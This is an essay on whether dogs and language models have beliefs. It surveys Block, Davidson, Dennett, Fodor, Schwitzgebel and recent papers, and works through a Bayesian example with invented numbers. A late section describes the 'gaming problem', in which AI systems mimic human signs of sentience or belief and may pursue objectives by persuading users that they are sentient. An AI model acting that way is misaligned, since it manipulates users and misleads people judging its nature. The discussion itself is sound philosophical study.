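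Conceptual functionalism, which defines mental states by their common-sense roles, is the more liberal version, because the robot could satisfy all the common-sense generalisations. Psychofunctionalism requires a match with scientific psychology, so it can exclude robots whose inner workings are too unlike ours. But it may also exclude creatures that do have beliefs. Block returns to the Martians with whom we trade, argue and share novels. Suppose that their brains use more computation to save memory, while ours use more memory to save computation, and that they reason with more axioms and fewer rules than we do. They might fail every detailed test of human psychology and still obviously believe things.

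Psychofunctionalists could avoid this result by using a universal psychology that covered all creatures with minds. But they would have to know which creatures to study before they had a theory of which ones have minds. Block admits that other sciences began with a rough, intuitive list of examples and improved it, and that psychology might do the same. If it can, he says, the problem disappears, but nobody yet knows whether it can. Animal researchers already do something like this when they start with species that seem to have beliefs and look for principles that apply to more than one of them.

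Functionalists face the same dilemma when they describe inputs and outputs. If outputs are movements of arms and legs, snakes don't count as having minds, and neither would any intelligent creature shaped like a snake. If outputs are signals in neurons, no machine without neurons counts. A functionalist could require only that there be some inputs and outputs of any kind, but then Bolivia's economy would qualify. Block also imagines a badly burned patient who communicates by thinking exciting and dull thoughts, which produce the dots and dashes of Morse code in a recording of her brain activity. Her brain states have become part of her output equipment, which suggests that outputs can take indefinitely many physical forms if mental states can.

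To deal with unusual bodies, Sydney Shoemaker suggested that a brain in a vat has mental states if it could be connected to a normal body without changing its internal structure, and its states would then play the usual roles. Block calls this very promising, but objects that only science could tell us which brains meet the condition, so a functionalist who accepts the proposal can no longer rely on common sense and must return to psychofunctionalism. He does not claim to have a conclusive refutation. He means his argument to shift the burden of proof to those who think that some description of inputs and outputs fits all creatures with minds and nothing else.

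### Belief or only experience?

For animals and AI systems, it matters whether the robot is a counterexample to functionalism about belief or only to functionalism about experience. Block's answer depends on how closely the robot resembles us. If it matches us only in the ways that common sense describes, he sees no independent reason to credit it with any mental states. If every true psychological theory about us is also true of the robot, he thinks we have good reason to say that it has beliefs and memories. For example, psychologists might discover that to remember something is to store a sentence-like object that expresses it. If one of the little men has stored such an object, we may have reason to say that the robot remembers. Block sees no comparable reason to say that it feels anything, because he doubts that psychology explains qualia.

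Someone might object that belief can't be separated so neatly from experience. If the robot is organised exactly like a person with a headache, it should believe that it has a headache, and if it has no qualia, that belief is false. Some philosophers hold that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. If they are right, a robot without pain can't believe that it is in pain, and at least one belief involves more than functional organisation. Block allows that such a belief could be mistaken. Even if he were wrong, the problem would most directly affect beliefs about one's own experiences, and would not obviously extend to beliefs about the weather or who is coming to the door.

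In a note to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block goes further and says that some systems run by little men are intelligent. He claims that others are not, because their states do not affect one another in the pattern that our mental states do. He does not defend this claim there, and it doesn't make him a functionalist. But his criterion is very close to the test a functionalist about thought would apply, and a system does not need qualia to pass it.

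## Philosophical arguments about belief without language and belief in machines

Block's criterion for thought is that a system's states affect one another in the pattern that our mental states do. The criterion does not mention language, but some philosophers have argued that only creatures with a language can have states in such a pattern. If they are right, the dog at the door does not believe that its owner is coming, even if it reliably goes there at the right time. A chatbot poses the opposite problem, because it produces fluent sentences on almost any subject but has never walked down a street or felt hungry. An account of belief that gives priority to language will tend to favour the chatbot over the dog, while an emphasis on perception and action will tend to do the reverse.

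### Barking up the wrong tree

In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1973), the philosopher Norman Malcolm describes a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Someone watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm considers this perfectly proper. He denies only that the dog *has the thought* that the cat went up the oak, because he reserves that phrase for creatures that can formulate propositions.

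The example is useful because the dog is wrong. There is no cat in the oak for the dog to react to, so it is natural to suppose that something in the dog represents the cat as being there.

Donald Davidson discussed the same dog in "Rational Animals" (1982) and concluded that it has no beliefs at all. His argument, which he had begun in "Thought and Talk" (1975), runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs come in networks. A creature can believe that the cat went up the oak only if it has many other beliefs, including general ones about cats and trees.
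2. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief is to understand that a belief can be true or false, and so that the world may differ from what one takes it to be.
4. Only a creature that communicates in a language can understand this.
5. Therefore only creatures with a language have beliefs.

Davidson accepted talk about what dogs believe as a convenient way to explain their behaviour, and often the only one we have. But someone who knew no engineering might similarly explain a heat-seeking missile by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, and the convenience of that explanation would not show that the missile wants anything.

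The claim about networks does not establish the conclusion by itself, since a dog might have its own network, but it does make the dog's belief hard to state. Davidson points out that the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight and the one the cat climbed last time. We could ask a person whether they believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, but it is unclear what would settle the question for a dog. It is also unclear whether the dog thinks of the oak as a tree. People who think of something as a tree generally believe that trees grow, need water and can burn. Davidson gives no fixed list of required beliefs, but he thinks that unless a creature has many beliefs like these, we have no reason to say that any of its beliefs are about trees.

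Stephen Stich raised a similar worry in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979). We might say that a dog believes there is a meaty bone in the yard, but the dog knows nothing about skeletons or what bones do in them. Stich observed that we are comfortable attributing a particular belief only when we can assume the believer has related beliefs much like ours. If we have no sentence that expresses exactly what the dog believes, perhaps it is a mistake to say that it believes anything.

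The usual reply is that a mental state can have content even if that content is imprecise. The dog's state distinguishes between trees the cat might be in, since the dog would presumably run to the maple if the cat hissed from there. It does not distinguish oaks from elms, so the word "oak" in our report is more specific than the dog's state. Similarly, a small child who says that her mother is at the bank may not know what a bank does, but she still has a belief about where her mother is.

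We can also say *of* the oak that the dog believes the cat is up it, where "oak" is our description of the tree and need not be the dog's. Davidson objected that the dog must still pick out the tree in some way. That is true, but it might do so by smell, appearance or position, and an experimenter could find out which by changing one of these at a time. Stich's worry therefore seems to be more about our vocabulary than about the dog. It would be more serious if the dog's behaviour showed no consistent distinctions between things, since we would then have no reason to attribute to it even a belief with coarse content.

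### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Davidson's most distinctive claim is that a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief. In his example, I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find nothing. To be surprised, he says, I must be aware of a contrast between what I believed and what I now find, so I must have a belief about my earlier belief. He thinks any creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise in this sense.

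This argument seems to confuse correcting a mistake with thinking of it as a mistake. If the dog finds no scent on the oak, stops barking and tries the maple, it has changed its state in response to evidence, but it need not have represented the earlier state as false. On most functionalist accounts, a belief must respond to evidence in this way, but the believer need not keep track of these responses. Young children also pose a difficulty for Davidson. A two-year-old appears to have many beliefs about where her toys are, yet children under about four usually fail the standard tests of whether they understand that beliefs can be false.

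Davidson requires language for belief because he thinks communication gives a creature the idea of an objective world. When two speakers respond to the same object and to each other's responses, each can distinguish the object from her own view of it. Language is therefore plausibly sufficient for grasping the contrast between belief and truth. To show that it is necessary, Davidson would have to rule out every other way of grasping the contrast. He admits in "Rational Animals" that he does not know how to do this, though he also has no idea what another way would be. So even by his own account, the argument fails as a proof. The premise about the concept of belief is doubtful for separate reasons.

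Davidson's argument makes language necessary for belief but not sufficient, so it does not imply that chatbots have beliefs. In a later essay on Turing's test, he argued that a judge could not learn from typed answers alone what a machine meant, or whether it meant anything, because the judge could not see how its words were connected with things in the world.

### Dennett and real patterns

Davidson thought that a person believes what a fully informed interpreter would take her to believe. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make rational sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett held another form of it and accepted that dogs have beliefs. To find out what something believes, he proposed treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act rationally on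 those beliefs and desires. In his view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well has beliefs.

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett illustrates the power of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires by imagining a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle in a house. A woman on the telephone says that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and asks him to buy some wine on the way. A human listener can predict at once that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this only by an immense calculation, and if he does not know about beliefs and desires, the human's success will look like magic to him.

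In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett considers whether beliefs are real or only useful fictions, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change together in steps. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some arrangements of five live cells, called gliders, move one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows about gliders can predict much of what happens on the grid without calculating each cell, though the prediction fails if something hits the glider. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more compact than a complete list of it. Gliders pass this test, and he thinks beliefs do too. He accepts that two interpreters might find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact that shows which of them is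 right.

Unlike behaviourism, interpretationism does not try to translate each belief into a list of things the believer would do. The behaviourist could not say what the desire for ice cream involves without mentioning other beliefs and desires. An interpretationist can mention them because she attributes them all together and tests the whole set against the behaviour. She can explain Gene's bare head in the rain by saying that he believes it will rain and likes getting wet.

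Both views, however, ignore inner workings. If Block's lookup-table machine behaved exactly like Aunt Bertha, a simple interpretationist would have to say that it shared her beliefs. Interpretationists can add conditions, such as Dennett's test of whether treating a thing as a believer explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This may exclude thermometers, but it does not obviously exclude the lookup table, whose physical details would be useless for predicting the conversation. A condition on how the machine produces its replies would exclude it, but adding one concedes Block's main point, that internal processing matters as well as behaviour.

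### Dispositions, and people who half believe

On dispositional accounts, believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions. On Robert Stalnaker's version, someone believes P if she is inclined to act in ways that would get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true. The dog's barking fits this account well, since it would help the dog get at the cat if the cat were in the oak.

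Eric Schwitzgebel associates a belief with a profile of dispositions to act, to draw conclusions, and to have experiences, such as feeling surprised when the belief turns out to be false. Nobody matches such a profile perfectly, and some people match only half of it. Suppose you are gradually forgetting a college roommate's surname. You could pick it out from a list but not produce it when asked, and in a few years you will be unable to do either. Schwitzgebel also describes Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is regularly surprised when a black student makes a clever remark. On his view, once we have described which dispositions Juliet has and lacks, there is no further fact about whether she really believes that all races are equally intelligent.

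This treatment of in-between cases suits animals and machines better than demanding a yes or no answer. The dog and a chatbot may both be in-between cases, for almost opposite reasons. The dog searches and waits as a believer would, and perhaps has some of the feelings, but it cannot say what it thinks and draws few of the conclusions we would. A chatbot can state the conclusions but may have none of the feelings.

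### Fodor's inner representations

Jerry Fodor thought that such accounts describe the effects of belief but not belief itself. He held that believing that the cat is up the oak consists in having an inner representation with that content that plays the causal role common sense gives to beliefs. The grammar of his proposed language of thought would explain why anyone who can think that the dog is chasing the cat can also think that the cat is chasing the dog.

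Fodor did not think that mental representations must be in a public language. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he took it as obvious that some creatures without speech can think, and concluded that thought must have some other medium. On this view, a dog's lack of language does not rule out its having beliefs. But we can't tell from a dog's behaviour whether its internal states have the structure of thoughts, and the same is true of a chatbot. A language model writes grammatical sentences, but its internal states are long lists of numbers, and Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that nothing about neural networks as such guarantees that their states have this structure.

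| Account | What matters for belief | The dog at the oak | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Mastery of a language and the concept of belief | No belief | Uncertain: fluent, but with little visible connection between words and things |
| Dennett | Whether belief and desire explain its behaviour well | Has the belief | Has beliefs if the attributions work over a wide range of behaviour |
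| Schwitzgebel | How much of the typical profile it fits | Fits part of it | Fits a different part |
| Fodor | Inner representations with the right structure and role | Probably, but behaviour does not settle it | Open until someone looks inside |

### Agents with a diary

The case that AI systems have beliefs may be easiest to make for a language model that works inside a larger program. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the "language agents" that other researchers built to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records what the agent observes in a file, in ordinary English. A language model scores these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and plans the agent's day, and the program adds the conclusions and plans to the file. One agent, whose goal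 was to hold a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting people, asked them what they would like to do there, and included their suggestions in its plans.

The party-planner meets the conditions for belief on most of the accounts in the table. Its behaviour would be hard to explain without mentioning the party, which is enough for an interpretationist, and it acts in ways that would tend to bring the party about, which is enough for Stalnaker. It also fits Fodor's account, because the sentences in its file have meanings and help to cause what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that its language of thought is English. They say that on Schwitzgebel's account the agent would be only a borderline believer if it had no experiences.

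Functionalists disagree about whether the agent has beliefs. Conceptual functionalists, who take the role of belief from common sense, should grant that it does, because its designers arranged the files to work as common sense says beliefs and desires do. Psychofunctionalists take the role from the science of human cognition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a psychofunctionalist may deny that the agent has beliefs, since a text file and a language model are organised so differently from a human mind. Block might see this denial as the chauvinism he warned about.

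I doubt that the file settles the matter so easily. A sentence in a file does nothing until the language model reads it, and someone who reads "the party is at five" in her own diary may think she wrote it down wrongly. Whether the agent's sentences are more like beliefs or like notes depends on what the model does with them, for instance whether it rejects a note that conflicts with the rest of the file.

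### Interpreting the model itself

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use names to examine whether language models have beliefs. They first defend the idea that a language model is a kind of cultural technology, like a printing press, whose output has meaning only because people's writing has meaning. This can work even for new sentences, if their meaning comes from the human text behind them. It works less well when a model invents a name for something that nobody has named and keeps using it for that thing, because the model has no earlier human use of the name to inherit. If the model had beliefs and intentions, they would explain how the name came to refer, and an interpretationist can say that it has them.

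Lederman and Mahowald do not claim that language models are conscious or intelligent. Interpretationism looks for patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole and does not require a particular inner counterpart for each belief, so very simple creatures could have beliefs. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, treats this permissiveness as a reason to reject interpretationism, because it attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. This is Block's charge of liberalism again, and people who do not already share the intuition that machines lack beliefs will not find it decisive.

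An interpretationist also has to say what a chatbot wants, a question that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take up in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* Beliefs and desires explain behaviour only together. If a chatbot answers "Canberra", it might believe that Canberra is the capital and want to inform us, or it might believe that Sydney is and want to mislead us. Varying the questions and the rewards could distinguish these interpretations, provided that the chatbot's aims stay fairly stable from one conversation to the next. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of inner representation, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have robust dispositions to act.

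David Chalmers has proposed a way to talk about such systems without first settling these disputes. He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers grants that language models plausibly have beliefs and desires if interpretationism is correct. Someone who rejects interpretationism can still agree that they have quasi-beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes these quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Philosophers can accept all this and still disagree about whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

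The computer scientist Murray Shanahan urged caution about using words like "believes" and "knows" for language models. He pointed out that a bare model computes which words are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. People can check such a belief against the world and revise it if they were wrong, but a bare model has nothing to check against. He allowed that the words may be more appropriate for a larger system that combines a model with sensors or access to other sources. Many readers thought he was saying that language models are merely text predictors. In a 2024 note he rejected that reading and explained that he was concerned with how we use words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later philosophy, and not with a metaphysical theory of what the models are. On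 this later account, our use of "believes" could reasonably change as we live with new kinds of system.

### Starting from what everyone can see

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that we should start, as we would with a person, from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They think nearly everyone in this debate mistakenly starts by choosing a theory of belief and then checking whether ChatGPT satisfies it. From their observation, they argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also acting, they say, and anything that acts has intentions and goals. They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents.

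They insist that they are using behaviour as evidence of belief, not claiming that anything that behaves like a believer is one, so Block's lookup table and his population of China do not refute their argument. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the bare possibility that he is innocent should not much affect our suspicion. An opponent must find a feature that belief requires and the lookup table lacks, and then show that language models lack it too.

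This is correct about the thought experiments, but the argument depends heavily on the observation at the start. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct results for an endless variety of sums, and few people think that it knows arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever can say that a calculator does not understand the sums and so does not really answer them. But then reliable output is not enough, and we need some reason to think that the chatbot understands. Their reason is that people can tell which things have minds. Because we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker, they put our accuracy at well over 99 per cent.

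Such a figure is weak evidence of accuracy in hard cases. Someone might classify 99 per cent of the mushrooms in her wood correctly because most are of one common kind, and still be bad at identifying rare ones. Nearly all the things with minds that we have met are people and animals, so we may be good at detecting minds in them but not in other things. Cappelen and Dever reply that we readily attribute thoughts to very strange creatures in fiction. But in fiction the author decides that the creature has a mind, so the reader's ability to detect one isn't tested.

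By contrast, *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meanings only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. If so, a chatbot that types "Canberra" has not told us anything, although we may still learn the name of the capital from it. Both sides therefore hold that genuine answering requires intentions. This shared view doesn't settle the dispute between Cappelen and Dever, who are more confident that the chatbot answers, and their opponents, who are more confident that it has no intentions.

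### Attempts to explain the belief away

Sceptics usually give a reason why a chatbot's behaviour is misleading evidence of a mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two such reasons.

One objection is that the behaviour is fragile. Language models succeed at some problems and fail at close variants. If a student did well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's, the tutor would suspect that she had memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have another cause. Models have often miscounted the letters "r" in "strawberry", but a model receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor thinking. People also make odd mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing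 that it was Noah. Models have made a similar mistake with the riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". They gave the traditional answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when the riddle had been changed to say that the mother was dead.

These replies show that one failure proves little. But if we used them to explain away every failure, no behaviour could count against belief. A person fooled by the question about Moses usually sees the mistake when someone points it out, and answers similar questions more carefully afterwards. We can fairly test the comparison between people and models by checking whether a model does the same.

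The other reason concerns how a chatbot was made and how it works. It only predicts the next word, the sceptic says, so there is no need to suppose that it believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this works only if the explanation from prediction competes with the explanation from belief and is better. Often the two don't compete. A man's neurons can explain why he opened the fridge, and it can still be true that he wanted a beer. Similarly, to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to produce the conclusion of an argument, and it may have learnt to reason in order to do so. The explanation from prediction is also not clearly better. It is simpler, but it fits anything the chatbot might say, so we can't use it to work out what the chatbot will say next.

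Grzankowski and colleagues concede that some explanations do compete. If a chatbot says that it is in pain, the human descriptions of pain in its training text plausibly explain this completely, since a system can learn to talk convincingly about pain without having any. Its statements about Canberra are different, because to learn to give the right capital for every country, a system must store, in some form, which capital belongs to which country. Such stored information is necessary for belief, but not sufficient.

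After responding to these objections, *Deflating Deflationism* offers a modest case for attributing beliefs to chatbots. People who use chatbots constantly describe them as knowing and believing things. The paper treats this practice as evidence about what our concepts of belief and knowledge cover, and so as a reason to attribute these states to chatbots unless good reasons against doing so appear. The practice is stronger evidence for states such as belief, which has plausible undemanding accounts like Fodor's, than for consciousness. A chatbot that met Fodor's conditions might lack much that goes with human belief and still have a real, if thinner, mental state.

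Ordinary practice can help us decide what sort of state to look for. But Fodor's conditions require inner states with the right causes and effects, and chatbot users do not observe those states. When users say "it knows", their remark is at most indirect evidence that the conditions hold.

### How readily people see minds

Ordinary practice is also weak evidence where people attribute minds too easily. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Almost everyone described the shapes as characters who chased, bullied or rescued one another. This tendency may be stronger with text. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper, as quoted in ACM Queue, warns that our tendency "to impute meaning where there is none" can mislead researchers as well as the public. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with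 ELIZA, and Grzankowski and colleagues themselves cite people taken in by that program as a case where the evidence from practice is defeated.

Cappelen and Dever answer that ELIZA fooled nobody for long, and that people have spent far more time with modern chatbots without the impression wearing off. This difference matters because longer contact exposes a system that works by a few tricks. However, it would be less likely to expose one that imitates believers well across many subjects.

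They also cite a study of more than 600,000 research papers, which found that describing technology in human terms had become more common, especially in papers about language models. But people who say that a triangle is bullying a circle do not think that triangles have intentions. Counting such phrases measures how people talk, and finding out which people mean them literally would require further questions.

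The worry about Block's robot, whose builders designed it to copy our winces, also arises for chatbots. Developers train them on human writing and on people's judgements of which replies are better, and this may favour replies that merely sound knowledgeable. The same worry applies to some extent to the dog, since people have bred dogs for thousands of years and presumably favoured those that seemed to understand them.

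## How behaviour can be evidence of a hidden state

Breeding and training could each have produced some of the signs of belief in dogs and chatbots. How strong those signs are as evidence of belief depends partly on how easily they could have arisen without it.

We face a version of the same difficulty with other people. We know many of our own thoughts directly, but we learn what others think from what they say and do. The problem of other minds is the question of what justifies our belief that anyone else has thoughts and feelings at all. Philosophers have mostly answered it either by analogy with oneself or by inference to the best explanation. Hardly anyone doubts that other people have minds, so the question here is how far each kind of reasoning extends to animals and AI systems.

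### Arguing from one's own case

In 1865, John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument from analogy for the existence of other minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, he had two reasons for thinking that the figures he saw walking and talking had minds. They had bodies like his, and he knew from his own case that feelings depend on having such a body. They also behaved in ways that feelings caused him to behave.

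Critics objected that nobody could check Mill's conclusion and that he was generalising from a single case. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied to the first objection that nobody could refute the conclusion either, so the impossibility of checking it counts neither for nor against it. The second objection looks more serious. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, remarks that his owning a purple bow tie is no reason to think that you own one. Yet it seems sensible for him to infer from his own case that thirst makes other people drink.

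Sober explains the difference by comparing two minds to two urns of coloured balls. If the urns' contents are independent, we learn nothing about one urn by drawing even a thousand balls from the other, but if they are connected, we may learn something from a single ball. The number of cases therefore matters less than whether a common cause connects the two minds.

The main common cause linking people and other animals is shared ancestry. Suppose that a person and a dog both pull back from a flame, that pain makes the person do it, and that both inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor. If pain also makes the dog pull back, the mechanism need only have evolved once, whereas a different cause in the dog would mean that evolution produced two mechanisms for the same inherited behaviour. Sober shows that, on modest assumptions about inheritance, the simpler history also makes the evidence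 more probable. His argument conflicts with Morgan's canon, the rule that researchers should explain an animal's behaviour by the lowest mental faculty that could produce it.

The argument is strongest for other people and strong for mammals, which are close relatives with similar nervous systems. It is weaker for insects, because their lineage split from ours much earlier and much of their behaviour that resembles ours evolved separately. Sober's example is "slave-making" in social insects, which gives us no reason to look for human motives in them. Language models share no ancestors with us. Sober thinks extrapolating from ourselves to computers is arguably unjustified, since we built them to produce the behaviour in question. He leaves open whether computers have minds, but concludes that we must judge them without relying on our own case.

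Hyslop also objects that arguing from behaviour alone assumes that like effects have like causes, which is often false. He prefers the principle that like causes have like effects. If brain states of a certain kind produce thoughts in me, similar brain states should produce similar thoughts in you. This principle helps to show that the dog has thoughts, but it doesn't help with a chatbot, because a chatbot has no brain.

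### The best explanation

Many philosophers now prefer to infer other minds the way physicists infer electrons, which nobody can see but which explain what we observe better than anything else does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Pargetter argued that beliefs and feelings explain other people's behaviour better than alternatives such as God controlling their bodies.

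Because this argument doesn't require the other creature to resemble us, it can cover species that behave quite differently. Its strength varies with the rival explanations. For people the rivals are outlandish. For a mammal, habit is a serious rival for any one action, such as going to the door at six, but a poor one for a wide range of flexible behaviour. An insect's fixed routines may account for more of what it does, so researchers need more evidence that it adjusts its behaviour to new information. With a language model, the main rival is that it reproduces patterns in human writing. (Block's lookup-table machine would be another, but such a table could not exist.)

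An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* notes that inference to the best explanation has the most trouble with felt qualities. Behaviour might show that something inside a person makes him wince, but not that he feels pain. Belief is easier in this respect if functionalists are right, because an inner cause with the right role is enough for belief.

Hyslop, who wrote that version, argues that functionalists can't claim this advantage, because functionalism is a theory about minds in general and nobody can know that it is true without first knowing that other minds exist. This objection seems fair against psychofunctionalism, which bases its account of belief on the study of many people's minds. But conceptual functionalism is meant to explain what "belief" means, and we can know that without first finding any believers.

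### A comparison of likelihoods

The idea behind both arguments can be stated more exactly. Behaviour supports the hypothesis that a belief is present to the extent that the behaviour is more probable with the belief than without it. Statisticians call the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence its likelihood. It differs from the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. Bayes' theorem connects them:

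P(belief | success) = P(success | belief) × P(belief) ÷ [P(success | belief) × P(belief) + P(success | no belief) × P(no belief)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(belief) is the prior, the probability we assign to the belief before the test. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability we should assign to the belief after a success.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A dog watches someone put food in the left-hand box, and we want to know whether it believes that the food is there. We lead it away, bring it back by another route and see which box it goes to, having made sure that it can't smell the food. We start with a prior of 0.3. We think that the dog would pass this test with probability 0.8 if it had the belief and 0.1 if it did not. If it passes, the posterior is

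(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.77

Now suppose we give a language model a written version of the task, with the same prior. Human writing contains countless stories about people who hide things and look for them, so a model that had picked up how such stories go might answer correctly without believing anything about the food. If training raises the probability of success without belief to 0.7, the posterior is

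(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.33

| Subject (invented numbers) | Success with the belief | Success without it | Posterior after success | Posterior after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Language model | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The model is more likely than the dog to pass, but its success tells us much less. Its failure also tells us less.

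Repeating the same test adds less evidence than one might hope. Ten successes would raise the model's posterior to about 0.62 if each were independent evidence, but that is unlikely, because a single ability to complete stories could produce all ten.

The calculation can't settle what a belief is. Someone who agrees with Davidson that belief requires language will assign a prior of zero to the dog's having beliefs, and no experiment can raise it. An interpretationist may say that a wide enough pattern of success just is belief, and so could not occur without it. These people can agree about every experimental result and still disagree about whether the dog has beliefs.

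### The gaming problem

The high figure for success without belief illustrates what the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the "gaming problem". Their 2023 essay, partly reproduced in YFile (2023), is about sentience, the capacity to feel. Gaming occurs when a non-sentient system uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that is likely to persuade people that it is sentient. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. An AI system might also have an objective that it could serve by persuading users of its sentience, and it could have one without being sentient, as the passage quoted by LSE (2023) points out.

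Birch doesn't think that the problem undermines research on animals. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he observes that researchers have to worry that a language model has learnt everything that humans find persuasive, but they don't have this worry about a mouse. He also says in Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023) that we don't know whether conscious experience requires a biological nervous system.

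The doubt about biology matters less for belief, at least to functionalists. But the gaming problem also applies to belief, because human writing is as full of signs of belief as of signs of feeling. People state opinions, give reasons, admit mistakes and say how sure they are. A system trained on their writing may do all these things for reasons unrelated to belief.

One reply is that training a system to imitate a competence may build that competence. Children learn arithmetic partly by copying worked sums, and we don't usually think this makes their later answers fake. Sober's account of common causes is compatible with this reply, since he points out that learning can connect two minds much as descent does. Students of the same teacher, for example, tend to resemble each other. He doesn't apply this to machines, but people and language models both learn from human language.

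In the invented example, the reply would raise the prior probability that the model had formed the belief. If our view of training led us to set that probability at 0.6, a success would raise it to about 0.63, even though success without the belief still had a probability of 0.7. The test would add only about 0.03, so our confidence would rest almost entirely on our view of training. The contrast Grzankowski and colleagues drew between naming capitals and talking about pain suggests that whether this view is reasonable depends on the competence being tested.

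### Babic and Wilson's pessimism

Babic and Wilson (2026) argue in *The Problem of Other AI Minds* that the standard answers to the problem of other minds will probably never establish whether AI systems like today's are conscious, even if those answers work for people and some animals. They find no useful analogy between our bodies and an AI system, which is more like a musical score than an organism because many machines can run it at once. Similar behaviour is evidence only if it plausibly has a similar source. If Mill had thought a hidden puppeteer was moving the people around him, their movements would have given him no reason to think they had feelings.

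In their view, inference to the best explanation also fails to show that chatbots are conscious. A chatbot's conversation, including its occasional claims to be conscious, is what we should expect from a prediction model that its developers designed to mimic human dialogue. Adding consciousness makes the explanation more complicated without improving it.

They also do not think that scientific theories of consciousness can fill the gap. The evidence for those theories comes from people, whose reports we trust because they resemble us, and from similar animals. Even if a process produces consciousness when neurons carry it out, it might not do so in a computer.

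Babic and Wilson think we can't find out whether AI systems are conscious. They don't conclude that these systems lack consciousness. Such a system might be aware of its own experience, and that awareness would outweigh any argument we could make from outside that it isn't conscious.

Their point about design applies fully to belief. The rest of the argument applies less well, because it starts from the premise that each of us can introspect only our own consciousness. On a functionalist account, if an outside observer could show that a state had the right role to be a belief, there would be no further fact that only introspection could reveal. Nicolas Malebranche drew a similar contrast in the seventeenth century. He held that conjectures about another man's thoughts are more certain than conjectures about his sensations, as Avramides (2023) records in *Notes to Other Minds*.

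The argument about scientific theories does cause some trouble for psychofunctionalists, much as Block's charge of chauvinism did.

### Tests unlike the training data

Another reply to the gaming problem is to find tests that imitation would not help a system pass. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed keeping information about consciousness out of an AI system's training and then asking it, for instance, whether it conceives of itself as anything other than its physical self. Babic and Wilson object that the words "conceives", "physical" and "self" already carry ideas about consciousness. To remove every such idea, developers would have to discard most literature, history and philosophy, leaving too little text to train a capable model.

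This objection is persuasive about consciousness, but much less so about particular beliefs. A researcher can invent a town, tell a model that the town's library has moved into the old railway station, and see how the model uses the information. The model might give directions, correct someone who says the station is empty, and work out which bus a library visitor should take. The training text contains nothing about this town, so success would rule out the kind of memorised answer that weakens the evidence about Canberra. It would not prove belief, because the training text does contain many stories about towns, and a general skill with stories might be enough.

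Researchers have also tested language models with methods borrowed from work on animals. Scientific American describes a study, co-authored by Birch, that adapted an experiment in which researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks of varying strength and noted when the crabs abandoned their shells. The aim was to avoid relying on models' self-reports, which may repeat what people say. But a published test can enter later training data, so a method that works on crabs for decades may soon stop working on language models.

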